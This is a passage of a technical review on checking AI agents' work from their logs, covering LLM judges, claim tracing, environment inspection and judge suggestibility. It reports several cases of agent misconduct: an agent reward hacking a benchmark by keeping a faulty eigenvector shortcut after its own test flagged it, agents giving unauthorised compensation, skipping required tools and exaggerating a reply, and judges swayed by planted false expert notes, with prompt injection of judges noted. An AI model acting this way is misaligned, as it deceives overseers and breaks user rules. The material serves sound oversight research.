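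On the Coursera task, the agent waited on the home page without searching or opening anything, then recommended Google's data analytics certificate and described its curriculum in detail. The home page showed the program's title and provider, and that it led to a certificate, but not whether it suited beginners, which was what the user most needed to know. The recommendation may well have been good, but the agent had taken most of it from memory. The judge made a smaller version of the same mistake when it initially accepted the program's title as evidence of what the program taught, and the researchers had to correct this.

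#### How well the judge agrees with people

People and the judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, each sorted 126 runs into four groups: failure, success without the required evidence, success with unsupported claims, and full success. They agreed on 115 runs (91.27%), with a kappa of 0.864. Agreement was lowest on visual tasks, at 86%. They rarely disagreed about whether the agent had completed the task, but disagreed more often about whether the evidence was enough.

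On the same runs, the same judge agreed with people 89% to 97% of the time when it worked from extracted evidence, depending on the length of the run, and 58% to 72% of the time when it worked from raw screenshots. The comparison somewhat favours extraction, because the judge saw the raw screenshots either at reduced size or only a few at a time. A judge that could take in every screenshot at full resolution might do better.

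Extraction can also lose the decisive detail. In one task, an agent recommended a piece of furniture from the site Chairish and described its round top and slim legs. The product photo showed both, so the human annotator counted the run as a full success. But the extraction step had left out these details, and none of the three judge models tested recognised the success.

Another disagreement involved a user who asked whether Oklahoma City had any active storm warnings. The agent used the weather site's search box and answered that there were none. The human annotator and one judge model accepted this answer, but the other two models did not, because the agent had not opened the city's alerts page. All four had the same log but disagreed about how thorough a search has to be before "none" is a safe answer.

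EVIDENT's standard is deliberately conservative. A reasonable answer can fail it by combining what is on the page with common sense, so a low grounded success rate doesn't mean that most of an agent's answers are wrong.

### Tracing a claim back to its source

Long runs often have several layers of text between the original source and the final answer. For example, a sub-agent summarises a document, and the main agent combines that summary with others. A snippet from the last summary may fully support the answer even if an earlier summary introduced an error.

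VeriTrail, a method from Microsoft Research, works backwards through these layers. It needs a record of which texts went into producing each later text. For each claim in the final output, it proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the texts that went directly into the final output, and a program numbers their sentences.
2. A model selects the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false.
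3. A model labels the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". Every part of the claim needs support to earn the first label.
4. The method moves back one layer and repeats the process. If the label was "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it follows only the texts that supplied evidence. If the label was "not fully supported", it goes back from every text it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
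5. It stops when it reaches the original sources, or after a chosen number of "not fully supported" labels in a row.

Microsoft's blog post *VeriTrail* gives an example in which a model answered a question from a set of news articles. The answer stated that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China, but the text from the previous layer stated only that such problems "may also contribute." VeriTrail found the claim not fully supported in two successive layers and traced the error to the final answer.

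If a claim has support in later layers but not in earlier ones, VeriTrail places the error in the earliest layer that supports it. This would help with the emails that AI Digest described, in which agents exaggerated Heifer's reply. Checking an email against that reply would reveal an exaggeration that checking it against the previous email would miss.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about news stories. The number of negative labels it needs before stopping had a large effect:

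| Stops after | Unsupported book claims found | Precision | Unsupported news claims found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 negative label | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| 3 negative labels in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |

With one label, more than half of the flagged book claims were supported. With three labels, most of the flags were right, but the method missed 29% of the unsupported book claims and 44% of the unsupported news claims. An auditor who has time to discard false alarms would choose the one-label setting.

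For comparison, GPT-4.1 Mini found only 17.7% of the unsupported book claims when given the whole book. These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better with either approach. The method also depends on an accurate record of where each text came from, and many agent logs don't show which earlier messages a summary was based on.

### How accurate the model checks are

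These methods depend on a model judging correctly whether the evidence supports a claim, and few studies have compared such judgments with human ones on agent logs. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) tested two models against human labels on 56 pairs of claims and evidence about people's emotions. One was a small model trained to recognise entailment, and the other was a larger model instructed to be strict. Each agreed with the human labels on 84% of the pairs.

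The audit in *EG-GRPO* is closer to the problem of agent logs. It checked which citation first supported each of 67 claims, and also whether the judge, Qwen-Flash, correctly determined if the search results supported the claim at all. The judge was right on 61 of the 67 (91.0%). With so few claims, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%, and even that range is probably too narrow because the claims came from only ten runs. The audit also doesn't separate claims the judge wrongly accepted from those it wrongly rejected, though wrongly accepting a claim is much worse if the verdict is an accusation.

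A judge is more likely to make an error when a verdict has many parts. *EG-GRPO* includes a question that requires seven facts, including when a concert tour ended, which continents it visited and where a scholar published an article. If a judge is right about each fact 91% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 0.91⁷, or 52%, chance of being right about all seven.

Meyer and colleagues report much higher figures, but theirs measure how often language models agreed with a program. They ran 744 checks on 97 calls, once with the program and once with each of two models. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the program on 737 checks (99.1%) and GPT-5.6 Luna on 736 (98.9%). These figures show consistency rather than accuracy, because a model and the program can make the same mistake. When the researchers examined the 15 disagreements, they found that the model was right in seven and the program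 in eight.

The program's errors all came from speech, such as mistaking a postal code for a quantity. The models' errors are more relevant to snippets. One model missed that an agent had switched a setting off and then on again. Another overlooked a clause, and a third gave a verdict that didn't fit the evidence it had just quoted.

The high agreement is probably due largely to how narrow the checks were. Each specified the value, the permitted margin of error and the part of the call to examine. The model agreed with the program on 76 of 88 calls when it judged broader requirements written in prose, and on 85 when it used the explicit checks. The researchers had also changed how they presented the evidence, so the wording of the checks may not explain the whole improvement.

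The researchers later checked verdicts from the main experiment against the transcripts, tool calls and account records. A sample of 72 verdicts, half passes and half failures, contained no errors. Of 116 further verdicts suspected of being wrong, 43 had wrongly failed the agent and one had wrongly passed it. The most common cause was an outdated marker in the log suggesting that someone had interrupted the agent. The second search targeted likely errors, so it can't give an error rate, but it suggests that this judge was far more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work.

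Checking claims one by one modestly improved SAURON's results. On 860 requirements, Sanayei and colleagues measured an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96 with the checks and 0.93 without them. Turning off only the model that checks interpretive claims lowered the score by the same amount, so the benefit came from judging meaning rather than comparing exact values. Removing all the checks reduced the cost by 40%.

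They also reviewed all 65 cases where SAURON disagreed with people on a larger set of 2,586 requirements. In 62 of them, the disagreement was about how to read the requirement rather than what the evidence showed. SAURON had often marked a requirement as unmet because of its literal wording or a single clause, when people thought the agent had satisfied it overall. For the refund log, this suggests defining "eligibility check" and "skipped" before looking for a better judge.

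## Checking a verdict against the files and systems the agent left behind

Some verdicts depend on facts that the log doesn't contain. In the refund log, for example, neither the timeout in event 4 nor the "pending" in event 6 shows how much money the customer received.

A log misses an effect when no tool reports it. It also rarely shows the final state of the files and databases, because it has only the output of the commands the agent ran, and a later command may have changed what an earlier one displayed. Finally, the log stops when the run does, so it would not show a bank rejecting the $72 two days later, or a shop employee noticing that the $80 also went through and reversing it.

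### One log, two outcomes

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem in 12 of its tasks, where an agent has to change something in a simulated system, for example by issuing a refund, booking a train or posting an invoice. The first time the agent makes the call to do this, the tool replies only that the operation is "pending" or "processing". Each task has one version in which the operation took effect and another in which it did not. The reply and everything before it are identical in both versions, so the agent has to look up the result, for example by listing the refunds on the order.

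The agent can receive an ambiguous reply in two versions of the task. In the first, the operation has taken effect, so an agent that retries without checking pays the customer twice. In the second, it has not, so an agent that stops without checking leaves the customer unpaid. Fifteen open-weight models completed 67 of 180 runs in the first version and only 14 of 180 in the second, compared with 70 of 180 when the reply was ordinary. In 235 of the 310 runs that produced the ambiguous reply, the agent neither successfully looked up the result nor successfully retried.

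A judge that reads only the log has no more information than the agent had. If the agent stops at "pending", both versions leave the same log, so a judge that has to answer "succeeded" or "failed" will be wrong about one of them. The benchmark's own scorer avoids this by reading the final state of the simulated system and the list of changes to it, and ignores the agent's description of what it did.

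### Judges that can look for themselves

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe an ordinary judge as a function:

verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is what the judge evaluates, such as a log, and C is whatever else the judge receives, such as a rubric. If neither contains the decisive fact, the judge has to guess. That fact may be the unrecorded state of a file or database, or something the model doesn't know, such as the latest prescribing advice for a drug. The alternative is a judge that opens files, runs code or searches for sources, and uses what it finds to decide what to check next and what verdict to give.

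The name comes from *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), in which three coding agents attempted 55 small AI projects with 365 requirements in total. Three people then assessed which requirements each agent had met, debating until they agreed. For OpenHands, one of the agents, a judge that could find and read the project's files matched this consensus on 90% of the requirements, compared with 60% for an ordinary judge. Most of the gain came from reading the right files. Agreement was 65% when the judge could only answer questions about the requirements, 76% when it also had a map of the project, 82% when it could read files, and 90% when it could locate the relevant ones. Giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts made it worse, because one mistake led to others.

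The models in that study are now old, but a broader test found a similar benefit. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models judge 516 runs of web research, file and database work, and office tasks. Giving the judges access to tools and the environment raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5 mini gained less than 2 points on database tasks but 31 on slide presentations, probably because it is hard to tell from a list of clicks what the finished slide looks like. Tools don't fully make up for a weaker model, though, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the text alone, more than GPT-5 mini did with tools.

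Tools are less useful when the judge already has the information it needs. On three benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two written answers, the survey by You and colleagues found no consistent advantage for judges that run their own checks.

A judge may also have evidence from outside the agent's log and fail to use it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps three records of each run: the agent's log, the audit logs of the services it used, and a snapshot of the environment afterwards. Its grading program, which applies fixed rules to tool calls and audit logs, found 27 safety violations. Gemini 3 Flash missed 12 of them, even though it had the full agent log and the grader's source code. When the researchers gave it the audit logs too, it missed the same 12 and added two false alarms. The model sometimes found reasons to excuse the agent where the program reliably applied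 its rules.

### How Agent-as-a-Verifier works

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, set out explicit rules for combining what the log shows with what an inspection finds. Their system returns a "certificate", which lists the claims, the checks for each one, the evidence and the verdict. Language models fill six roles, but ordinary code calculates the verdict, so no model can simply declare that a run passed. The system works as follows:

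1. **Extract the claims.** A model turns the run into a graph that shows which claims depend on which. It includes the agent's assertions, a claim for each recorded tool call, and a final claim about what the agent delivered. The model does this before any checks, so the results can't influence which claims it lists.
2. **Write the requirements.** A second model decides what must be true for each claim to hold. For the final claim, it sees only the task and some basic information about the environment before the run. It doesn't see the log, the agent's answer or the resulting files, so the agent can't lower the standard to something like "the provided tests pass".
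3. **Look for gaps.** A third model tries to describe a situation that meets every requirement but makes the claim false, or one that fails a requirement although the claim is true. For example, a customer who received both $80 and $72 would satisfy the requirement "the customer received $72". The system then repairs the requirements. If an objection still stands after the last round, the claim stays unverified.
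4. **Run the checks.** One model proposes a procedure for each requirement, such as running a test or inspecting a file. Another carries it out, and a third reviews the result and can order a repeat.
5. **Combine the results.** The code applies fixed rules to reach a verdict.

Each requirement has three parts:

o = (φ, β, σ)

The condition to check is φ, β is the minimum kind of evidence that can settle it (record or world), and σ states whether the condition is a "must" or a "should". A check returns an outcome z, which is "holds", "refuted", "unavailable" or "failed". It also returns the kind of evidence it used, b, and the strength of that evidence, ℓ. World evidence ranks above record evidence, and a result counts only if

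b ≥ β, and ℓ = conclusive whenever z = refuted

Under the first condition, nothing in the log can confirm or refute a requirement about the world. If a judge cites event 6 as proof that the customer received $72, the check fails, and it would fail even if the tool had returned "complete" instead of "pending". The second condition prevents a judge from ruling against a run on weak evidence.

The code gives the final claim one of five verdicts:

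- **Refuted:** there is conclusive evidence that the run broke a "must" requirement.
- **Verified:** every requirement holds, all the evidence is conclusive, and at least some of it is world evidence.
- **Supported:** every requirement holds and there is some world evidence, but part of the evidence is limited.
- **Partial:** some checks were impossible in the available environment, and all the others succeeded. A broken "should" requirement counts as an impossible check.
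- **Unverified:** anything else, such as a check that crashed. A run also stays unverified if every requirement holds but all the evidence comes from the log.

"Unverified" is an abstention, so it doesn't mean that the agent failed.

For the claims that lead up to the final one, the code uses a weakest-link rule:

v(c) = min(v_local(c), v(c₁), …, v(cₙ))

Here v_local(c) is the verdict from the claim's own checks, and c₁ to cₙ are the claims that c depends on. The final claim is exempt because an agent can reach the right result through a faulty argument. In the refund log, the customer may have been eligible even though the agent had no basis for thinking "eligibility is fine".

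### The refund under these rules

Suppose the task statement had included the shop's refund policy. The second model might then have written three "must" requirements:

| Requirement | Evidence that can settle it |
|---|---|
| The customer was eligible | World: the shop's order records |
| The customer received exactly one refund, of $72 | World: the payment records |
| The agent checked eligibility before the refund | Record: the agent's tool calls |

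The run fails the third requirement because none of its four tool calls is an eligibility check. If the log is complete, the verdict is "refuted" whatever the payment records show. Under these rules, the log alone can therefore be enough to refute a run, but not to verify one.

If the agent had made the check, the verdict would depend on the inspection:

| Result of the inspection | Verdict |
|---|---|
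| The customer was eligible and received one refund of $72 | Verified |
| The same, but the records cover only one of the shop's two payment providers, and the check assumes the other paid nothing | Supported |
| The customer was eligible, but the verifier has no access to the payment records | Partial |
| The payment query crashes, or the check relies on event 6 | Unverified |
| The customer received both $80 and $72 | Refuted |

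### The test on 445 runs

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. They used five recorded runs of each task, 445 in all, and rebuilt the final environments by replaying the agents' commands. The verifier ranked each task's five runs by verdict and received credit if its top choices included a run that had passed the benchmark's own tests. All five runs had passed in 50 tasks and none had passed in three, so only the other 36 tasks show how well the verifier chooses.

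The verifier, using GPT-5.6 Luna, got credit on 30 of those 36 tasks. The same model got credit on 24 when it scored the text of the logs using an earlier method, LLM-as-a-Verifier. The best published result for that method, with a different model, corresponds to about 28.

The scoring rule probably favours the new system. When several runs tie for first place, a system gets credit if any of them passed, and ties are much more likely with five verdicts than with fine-grained numerical scores. The new system's lead over the best earlier result is also only two tasks.

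The six failures had three causes:

- In two tasks, the verifier approved a failed run because it had checked the agent's work against files that the agent itself had produced.
- In two others, it rejected the only passing run because it read one clause of the task too literally.
- In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks. One of them needed an image-recognition model that the test environment couldn't run.

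Sun, Chen and colleagues leave tests of the individual components to future work, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from inspecting the environment, how much from writing the requirements without seeing the agent's account, and how much from the extra computation.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was also tested in every role on selected tasks where Luna had made mistakes. In one task, an agent had to find the fifth most similar document to a query. Luna treated the agent's own ranking as proof and verified a wrong answer, while Terra returned "partial". But both models approved a database recovery after comparing it with the agent's own repaired database. Both also rejected a correct video-processing program because it imported `sys`, a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed.

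The verifier takes tens of minutes to certify a run, whereas the earlier method makes about five comparisons per task, each taking a few seconds. An analyst with thousands of logs could therefore use the verifier only on a small selection, such as runs that a faster judge had flagged.

#### A rewarded solution that broke the requirement

In one task, the verifier found a mistake that the benchmark had missed. The agent had to write a fast program that finds the dominant eigenvalue λ of a small matrix A and the corresponding eigenvector v. The task required the results to satisfy A·v = λ·v, within a small tolerance for rounding.

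For a 2×2 matrix A with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the agent's program computed the eigenvector for eigenvalue λ as v = (b, λ − a). This formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but if a is very large, the computer may round λ to exactly a, which makes the second entry of v zero. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one where this happens, with a and b both about −5.4 × 10²³, c = −0.53 and d = 0.93. The second entries of A·v and λ·v should be equal, but for this matrix they are 0.53 and 0.

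The benchmark had given the program full marks, but it tested correctness on a single ordinary random matrix of each size. The speed test used 100 more of each size and never checked the answers.

The paper calls this reward hacking, meaning the agent satisfied the tests instead of the task. It could also be an ordinary numerical bug, since few users will need a matrix with entries that large. However, the agent kept the faulty shortcut after one of its own stress tests reported a failure on a 2×2 matrix. Anyone can confirm the failure, whatever the agent's motive, by running the program on the matrix in the certificate.

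The example also makes the result of 30 out of 36 harder to interpret. Credit depended on the benchmark's marks, so the verifier could lose credit by correctly rejecting a run that the benchmark had wrongly passed.

### GroundEval: fixed rules instead of a judge

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) leaves the verdict entirely to a program. A person first reviews a "contract" that specifies what the agent must check, which sources it may use and which dates they may come from. The program then compares the agent's answer and recorded tool calls with the contract. The same log and contract always produce the same score.

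The contract covers three types of question. For claims that something doesn't exist, the program checks whether the agent searched all the required places. For questions about what a person could have known, it checks whether the agent used only sources that person could access at the time. For questions about causes, it looks for a documented link between the two events, such as a shared ticket number.

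The score combines the answer with the route the agent took to it:

S = (w_a × answer score + w_t × route score) × (1 − v)²

The variable v is the rate at which the agent broke rules on access or dates. The weights depend on the type of question. For claims of absence, the answer has a weight of 0.3 and the route has a weight of 0.7.

Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the records of a simulated company. One question was whether a page existed on the company's internal wiki. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that it didn't exist. The answer scored 0 and the route scored 0.273, with no violations, for a total of 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two other language models scored the same answer at 0.90 and 0.85.

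This comparison is unfair because the two models had only the question and the agent's written answer. It shows that an unsupported answer can look convincing, but it doesn't show that a judge with the log would have missed the mistake.

Another odd result is that DeepSeek's average answer score on 39 questions about absence was lower with access to the company's records (0.359) than without it (0.487). The agent may have searched badly and trusted what it found, but the questions or the answer key could also be at fault.

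GroundEval would suit the verdict "skipped a required check". If the contract required an eligibility lookup before any refund, the program would find the lookup missing. But GroundEval drafts its contracts by observing a run, and a draft based on the refund log would probably leave out the lookup because the agent never made one. The reviewer would have to notice the omission and add the requirement. The program also scores the agent's recorded steps, not the final state of the payment system, so it couldn't determine whether the $72 arrived.

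### When the environment has gone or changed

An inspection is useful only if the environment still reflects what the agent did. The judge in *EVIDENT* relies on screenshots from the run and never revisits the websites the agent used, because their content changes. The screenshots also show what the agent could have known at the time. Even test environments can stop working over time. Sun, Chen and colleagues had to leave two Terminal-Bench tasks out of a separate live experiment because a server that supplied necessary software no longer existed.

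Other people or earlier runs may also have changed the environment. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests computer-using agents as their environment changes, found that leftover messages in an uncleared mail store had contaminated early runs in a simulated clinic. In the refund case, if an employee reversed the $80 payment that evening, an analyst checking the next morning would find nothing wrong. A snapshot from the end of the run would avoid this problem, but it would still show the $72 as pending. An analyst may therefore need both a snapshot and a later inspection, with the time of each.

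A snapshot also needs to list the folders it covers, as the verifier's snapshots do. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a missing file didn't exist or was in a folder that nobody saved.

Without a snapshot, researchers can try to rebuild the environment by repeating the agent's actions. Sun, Chen and colleagues did this, as did Shi and colleagues. The result may differ from the original if a command depends on the time, random numbers, the network or a software version. Some actions can't be repeated safely. For example, replaying the refund log against the real payment system could send the customer more money.

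Shi and colleagues excluded searches for fast-changing information, such as prices, and office tasks whose final state varied between replays. Their gain of about 13 points therefore comes from tasks that are relatively easy to reproduce and may be smaller on other tasks.

The survey by You and colleagues warns that a judge's own actions can have unwanted side effects and expose it to prompt injection, in which text in a file or web page gives the judge new instructions. Working on an isolated copy limits the side effects, but the copy will still contain any planted instructions.

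### Violations that leave the final state intact

A correct final state doesn't show that the agent followed the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 runs in which a judge flagged GPT-5's conduct as an airline's customer-service agent, even though it had received full marks. On review, 30 of the 32 involved real violations, such as offering unauthorised compensation or misstating the cancellation rules. In the other two, the judge had blamed the agent for the simulation's behaviour.

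*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found similar problems in runs with perfect scores. In 11 instances, an agent did arithmetic in its reply instead of using the required calculator. If the result is right, the database looks the same as if the agent had used the calculator.

The verdict "skipped a required check" has the same difficulty. If the customer was eligible, the shop's records can show that the refund was proper, but they would look the same whether or not the agent had checked. Only a record of the agent's actions can show that it skipped the check. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues score the final state, the agent's conduct and the evidence for its report separately. An agent that tries to edit a protected file fails on conduct even if its final code passes every test.

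### Someone still has to choose the checks

An inspection covers only what someone thought to check. Agent-as-a-Verifier's code applies its rules consistently, but models still write the requirements, choose the procedures and review the results. One omission can let a bad run pass, as it can when a verdict is split into claims.

Checks written in advance can also be wrong. *EnvOS* reports six cases in which its checkers rejected correct behaviour because they looked for exact strings instead of the intended meaning. It also reports five test cases that a deliberately deficient agent could pass.

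Still, a saved check is easier to challenge than a judge's general impression. A reviewer can read the database query that counted the refunds, notice that it covered only one payment provider, and run a better one. This makes the evidence more reliable, but a model that gives the final verdict can still gather good evidence and then contradict it.

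## Whether the judge's verdict depends on the evidence it cites

A judge can cite snippets that support its verdict without relying on them, so that it would have reached the same verdict even if the snippets had been different. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew the same distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. They called a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model used the source. Up to 57% of the citations they tested were not faithful.

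Support and reliance can combine in four ways. In these examples from the refund log, the judge's prompt also includes a note that a reviewer has marked the run as a failure.

| Support | Reliance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The judge cites the eligibility rule and all four tool calls for "skipped a required check". Without the rule, it would return a different verdict. |
| Yes | No | The judge cites the same events but is following the reviewer. It would return the same verdict without the rule. |
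| No | Yes | The judge takes the $80 request in event 4 as proof that the customer received two refunds. Without event 4, it would count only one. |
| No | No | The judge cites the price lookup in event 2 as proof of a skipped check, and would fail the run whatever the log contained. |

In the second case the verdict is right, and a person who checks the snippets will find nothing wrong. But a judge that follows the reviewer will also fail a run in which the agent did check eligibility, and it will probably find something to quote. This matters because an analyst typically checks a few verdicts by hand and trusts the judge with thousands. The mistake in the third case is easier to find and correct, because the judge at least responds to what is in the log.

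### A false note about an expert review

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether judges that can gather their own evidence stick to it. The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each had the agent's full log and tools for inspecting the environment, and was told to investigate before giving a verdict. The roughly 980 runs came from five datasets: the database, file and web-research tasks in AJ-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and SWE-bench Verified. Each dataset's own checks supplied the correct verdicts.

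Each judge assessed every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note to the system prompt and had the judge assess the run three more times. The note claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and "determined with confidence" that the agent had left some requirements unmet or, if the judge had originally failed the run, that the agent had met them all. The note therefore always contradicted the judge's original verdict, and it gave no facts about the run.

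The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong after the researchers added the note.

| Judge | Database | Files | Web research | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 48 | 40 | 36 | 39 | 37 | 40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77 | 57 | 14 | 33 | 12 | 39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48 | 29 | 6 | 14 | 36 | 27 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 10 | 27 | 18 | 3 | 17 |

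The paper's figure of "up to 40%" matches the average for Opus 4.7. Some individual results are worse, including 77% for Qwen3-235B, though that figure comes from only 47 verdicts. Sonnet's low rates on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench may partly reflect bias toward its own work, since Sonnet 4.6 was also the agent in those runs.

A judge's accuracy without the note poorly predicted whether it would resist the note. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four without it, at 76.3%, but its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four, if such notes appeared only where its verdict was correct. In the same case, Sonnet 4.6 would fall only from 74.7% to 66.8%.

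It can be reasonable for a judge to change its verdict here. An expert's confident opinion is some evidence, and the judge could not tell that the researchers had made it up. The comparison also lacks a second round without the note, so a few of the changes may be due to chance. But in many cases the judge itself had just confirmed that the expert was wrong.

#### Wording, authority and direction

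Brown and colleagues varied the note in a test on Sonnet 4.6 to find out what made it influential. The note claimed that a failed run contained certain types of error, and the judge marked each type as present or absent. They measured how many of the originally unmarked error types the judge now marked as present.

- A note that stated the errors as fact led the judge to mark 65% of them. One that only asked it to verify them led to 22%.
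- The figure was 80% when the note named a domain expert as the source, 62% with no source, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier language-model judge.
- "Definitely" produced 62%, and "possibly" produced 22%.

The strongest version had an effect of 77% when placed in the system prompt, but only 43% when placed at the end of the log as one of the agent's own messages. An agent's account can also sway a judge, but here an instruction from outside the run had more effect. Even a weak comment, from someone who had "only skimmed" the run, reversed an average of 11% of correct verdicts across all four judges.

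A false claim of failure usually reversed a larger share of correct verdicts than a false claim of success. On web research, false claims of failure reversed 53% of correct pass verdicts, while false claims of success reversed 14% of correct fail verdicts. Three of the other datasets showed the same pattern, but on SWE-bench false claims of success reversed the larger share (36% against 21%). A careless comment in the prompt is therefore especially risky when the verdict is an accusation.

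#### More work did not always help

The two open-weight models resisted the note better in runs where they investigated for more turns, but the Claude models changed more correct verdicts in such runs. The correlation between turns and harmful changes was +0.23 for Sonnet 4.6 and +0.21 for Opus 4.7, compared with −0.12 for Qwen3-235B and −0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B.

These correlations are weak, and the judges decided for themselves how long to work. Difficult runs probably take more turns and also leave more doubt about the verdict, so the results don't show that extra investigation made the Claude models more suggestible. But they do show that a long list of checks doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from them.

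#### How the judges went wrong

For each harmful change, three language models compared the judge's work with and without the note and chose one of three explanations:

- **Deferring after a correct finding.** In a database task, the judge confirmed that the agent had inserted all 200 customer records. It then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the run.
- **Inventing support.** One task required three distinct, non-empty macros for a text editor. The judge confirmed that the agent had written them, but lowered its score because two were not "meaningful", which the task had never required.
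- **Stopping early.** An agent had to analyse a company's employee database but built its own table of 12 people instead. Without the note, the judge counted the 300,024 real employees and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note claiming success, it stopped at the small table and gave 95.

Deferring accounted for 75% of harmful changes by Opus 4.7 and 67% by Sonnet 4.6. The open-weight models' failures were spread more evenly across the three types. The paper's introduction attributes the 75% to Opus 4.6, and an appendix also names that model, but the methods and results tables name Opus 4.7, so "4.6" is probably a mistake.

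Three people also classified 97 harmful changes without seeing the models' labels. By majority, they attributed 73% to deferring, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invention. They agreed with the models on 74% of cases. The models labelled 26 of the 97 as invention, almost three times as many as the people did, so the paper's estimate of how often judges invent support is probably too high.

A check for support would catch the database example, because the records that the judge cited support the opposite verdict. Other cases are harder to catch. In one web-research task, the agent named a Wikipedia page and gave a footnote, but no link. The judge accepted this as a sufficient reference all three times without the note and rejected it all three times with the note. The footnote gives some support to either verdict, so only comparing the two conditions shows that the note changed the verdict.

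Judges can also overrule evidence without saying so. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had judges list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. In most cases where a judge ruled firmly one way despite mixed evidence, it had already listed the evidence on the other side.

#### Attempts to reduce the effect

Brown and colleagues tried four countermeasures with Sonnet 4.6. They also counted how often the note corrected a verdict that had been wrong.

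| Countermeasure | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts made correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass that overturns unsupported failures | 16% | 29% |

Making the judge cite evidence for each criterion did little to protect its correct verdicts, so a requirement to quote the log may be a weak safeguard.

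The one-line warning worked best, though Brown and colleagues stress that it also removed more than half of the corrections. The trade-off still looks favourable. The judge was initially right about three quarters of the time, so in 100 runs the warning would save about ten correct verdicts and lose four or five corrections. Also, only about a third of the corrections across the four judges came from better investigation. In one of these, the note led the judge to find an archived copy of a blocked web page, which proved the agent wrong.

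The warning may work less well elsewhere, because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note they would use. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which judges moved towards earlier scores even when they were told to disregard them. This is relevant to systems such as CAISI's cheating reviewer, which sees the official score. An analyst could run the judge once without the score and once with it, and have a person review any disagreements.

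Another approach is to make the judge record its evidence before it gives a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open-weight models compare pairs of summaries that carried false labels about who wrote them, and then revealed the true labels. The models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. When they had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed only 5% to 22%. Much of this improvement may come from ties, because the summaries were paraphrases of each other and the new procedure made the models call them equal far more often.

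### Testing reliance by editing the log

A judge's explanation often leaves out what influenced the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached false labels to answers and swapped them between the two answers in a pair. The judges favoured answers labelled with a recent date or a human author, but their explanations never mentioned the labels. An analyst can test more directly whether a verdict depends on the cited snippets by rerunning the judge after deleting them, keeping only them, or replacing them with snippets that support the opposite verdict.

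DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined scores for the first two tests. ERASER is a benchmark for models that mark the passages behind their predictions. Let x be the full log, r the cited snippets, and m(·) the probability that the judge returns its original verdict when it sees only the text in the brackets. Then

deletion score = m(x) − m(x without r)

keep-only score = m(x) − m(r)

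A high deletion score means the verdict depended on the snippets. A low keep-only score means the judge reaches the same verdict from the snippets alone. DeYoung and colleagues call these scores "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency". A low sufficiency score doesn't show that the snippets establish the verdict, because the judge may reach it on weak evidence.

If the model's probabilities aren't available, an analyst can estimate them by running the judge many times. In an invented example, two judges both return "skipped a required check" for the refund log and cite the rule in event 5 and the refund in event 6. The analyst runs each judge 20 times on each version of the log and records how often it returns that verdict.

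| Version of the log | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 90% | 90% |
| Without events 5 and 6 | 15% | 85% |
| Only events 5 and 6 | 70% | 90% |
| Event 5 edited to require no check | 5% | 85% |
| Without events 1 and 2 | 85% | 90% |

Judge A's deletion score is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, and judge B's is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The edited rule confirms the difference, because judge A drops the accusation when the policy no longer requires a check, while judge B almost always repeats it. In the control, shown in the last row, deleting two events that neither judge cited makes little difference, so judge A isn't simply reacting to a shorter log.

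The keep-only score is misleading here. Judge B gets the best possible score, 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, because it returns a verdict against the agent whatever it is given, including the snippets alone. Judge A's worse score of 0.20 is reasonable, because two events alone can't rule out an eligibility check elsewhere in the log. Keep-only tests work better for verdicts that something happened than for verdicts that something is missing.

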